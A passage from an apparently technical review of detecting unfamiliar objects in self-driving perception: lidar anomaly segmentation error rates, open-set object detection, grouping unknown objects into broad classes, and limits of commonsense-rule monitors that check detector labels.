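Even an 11% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections, because only about one point in 2,200 is anomalous. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, ReinSeg flags 20.55 million normal points in 1,960 scans, or roughly 10,500 per scan, along with about 42 anomalous ones. Only 0.4% of the points it flags are anomalous. Neighbouring points can form a single false object, so there would be far fewer false objects than false points, but ReinSeg's published results don't include the number of false objects.

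About 97% of the false flags are on the road surface. A rule that flat ground is not an obstacle could in principle remove them and raise the share of correct flags to around 10%. But Nekrasov and colleagues warn that programs that remove the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many small objects.

Most of the drop in false flags from LIDO to ReinSeg came from adapting the lidar network to the STU recordings, which reduced the flagged normal points from 67.54 million to 24.94 million. Adding cameras removed another 4.4 million. The adaptation raised average precision only from 28% to 30%, and the cameras then raised it to 36%.

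In DriveOSS, cameras gave no consistent benefit. Adding them to one network improved recognition of known classes on roads similar to the training data, but made it worse at ranking unknown objects with all five scoring methods tested. This may be because the test scenes came from different places, so the images differed from the training images in ways unrelated to the unknown objects.

When set to catch 95% of the unknown points in DriveOSS, LIDO wrongly flagged 33% of the normal ones, and every other method flagged more. Yan and colleagues also tested the methods with a threshold chosen on separate validation data, which is closer to how a car would use them. The points LIDO then called unknown overlapped with the truly unknown points by only 1.07%, the best result of any method. Because the false flags also replaced correct labels, LIDO's average overlap score for known classes on the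 same scenes fell from 41% to 23% once it could call points unknown.

### Does a broader class work?

These lidar methods at best separate the known from the unknown. Finding whole unknown objects and giving them a broader class is a newer task, especially in three dimensions. *DDStereo* (2026) notes that three-dimensional open-set detection, in which a detector can report objects outside its trained classes, has received little attention.

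In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced 15,704 objects of untrained classes in everyday photographs. A detector with no "unknown" output drew a good box around 67% of them and gave every one a known label. For example, it called trucks "car" in 66% of cases. An unfamiliar object can therefore receive a wrong label that many commonsense rules would accept.

Adding a "not known" output almost eliminated those wrong labels, but the detector then reported only 0.5% of the unknown objects. It still drew boxes around most of the others, but discarded them in the final step, which keeps only 100 boxes per image. The detector gave patches of background higher "not known" scores than real unknown objects, so background filled the list. Reversing the ranking by this score raised the share of unknown objects found to 38%. Training a separate part of the detector to score how well a box fits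 any object raised it to 43.5% and lowered the score for known classes by less than one point.

NEST found between 30% and 44% of unknown objects across three benchmarks. This measure does not penalize calling background "unknown", so it is unclear how many needless slowdowns would accompany these detections.

NEST then assigns each unknown object to a group such as "animal", "vehicle" or "furniture". It learns a region of features for each group from the known members and widens the region to fit unknown ones, so a zebra can count as an animal even if the detector has learned only dogs and giraffes.

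| Classes used in training | Unknown objects found that received the right group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 65% |
| 40 | 37% |
| 60 | 50% |

The 65% is partly due to how the benchmark defines the right answer. With only 20 trained classes, many groups had too few known members to be available, so "object" was the right answer for about half of the unknown objects. With 60 classes, "object" was never right, so the 50% result is a better guide to how well the system chooses a useful group.

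That is too low for a planner to rely on the group alone. A competing method in the same test assigned a bus to the group "accessory", which would be worse than "unknown" if the planner then treated the bus as unable to move. Backing off is safest when the planner uses the group only to add caution, never to ignore an object. The results might also differ in traffic, where there are fewer kinds of object but many are distant or partly hidden. In simulated traffic, Kimbrell and colleagues' rules flagged only about a third of frames containing animals that were not in the training data, which gives no reason to expect much better results there.

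### Rules that need a name

Most commonsense constraints apply to a particular class. If the label is "unknown", a monitor that looks for contradictions has no such rule to apply and passes the object, whatever its size or speed.

A monitor that requires support for every label can reject reports that a car should act on. For example, Gilpin's program would reject "an unknown object crosses the street" because her rules don't allow objects to move by themselves.

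Some rules don't depend on an object's label. For example, a solid object shouldn't vanish, and Gilpin's threat rule depends only on whether something is large, near and moving. These rules can protect a car from an unfamiliar object, but they can't determine whether its label is right.

A wrong label can be more useful to a monitor than "unknown". If a detector calls a chair a vehicle, a size rule for vehicles may catch the error, but the monitor can't apply that rule to a chair with no label. This advantage disappears when the object fits the wrong class well. A clothes rack labelled "pedestrian" may be about as tall as a person, and pedestrians often stand still too.

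Commonsense rules can also reject correct labels in rare scenes. Suppose one road object in a million is a surfboard, and a detector recognises 90% of surfboards but gives that label to one in 100,000 other objects. Among 10 million objects, it would label about 9 surfboards correctly and 100 other objects wrongly. A monitor that rejected every "surfboard" label would be right in about 92% of its rejections, but it would also reject every correct label. More accurate knowledge of what is normally on the road would not change this, because surfboards are rare there. Rejecting a correct label does little harm if the planner still avoids the object, but it could cause a crash if the planner treats the rejection as evidence that the road is clear.

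Testing a monitor on enough rare scenes is difficult. Gilpin, in *Accountability Layers*, notes that data on failures are unavailable and that collecting them by driving into dangerous situations would be unethical. She proposes using image generators to create realistic scenes such as fallen signs, shadows before tunnels and trucks carrying traffic lights. These images could show how often a monitor rejects a correct but unusual label. However, a generated image has no lidar points or tracking history, so a tester would have to add both before using it to check rules about size and movement.
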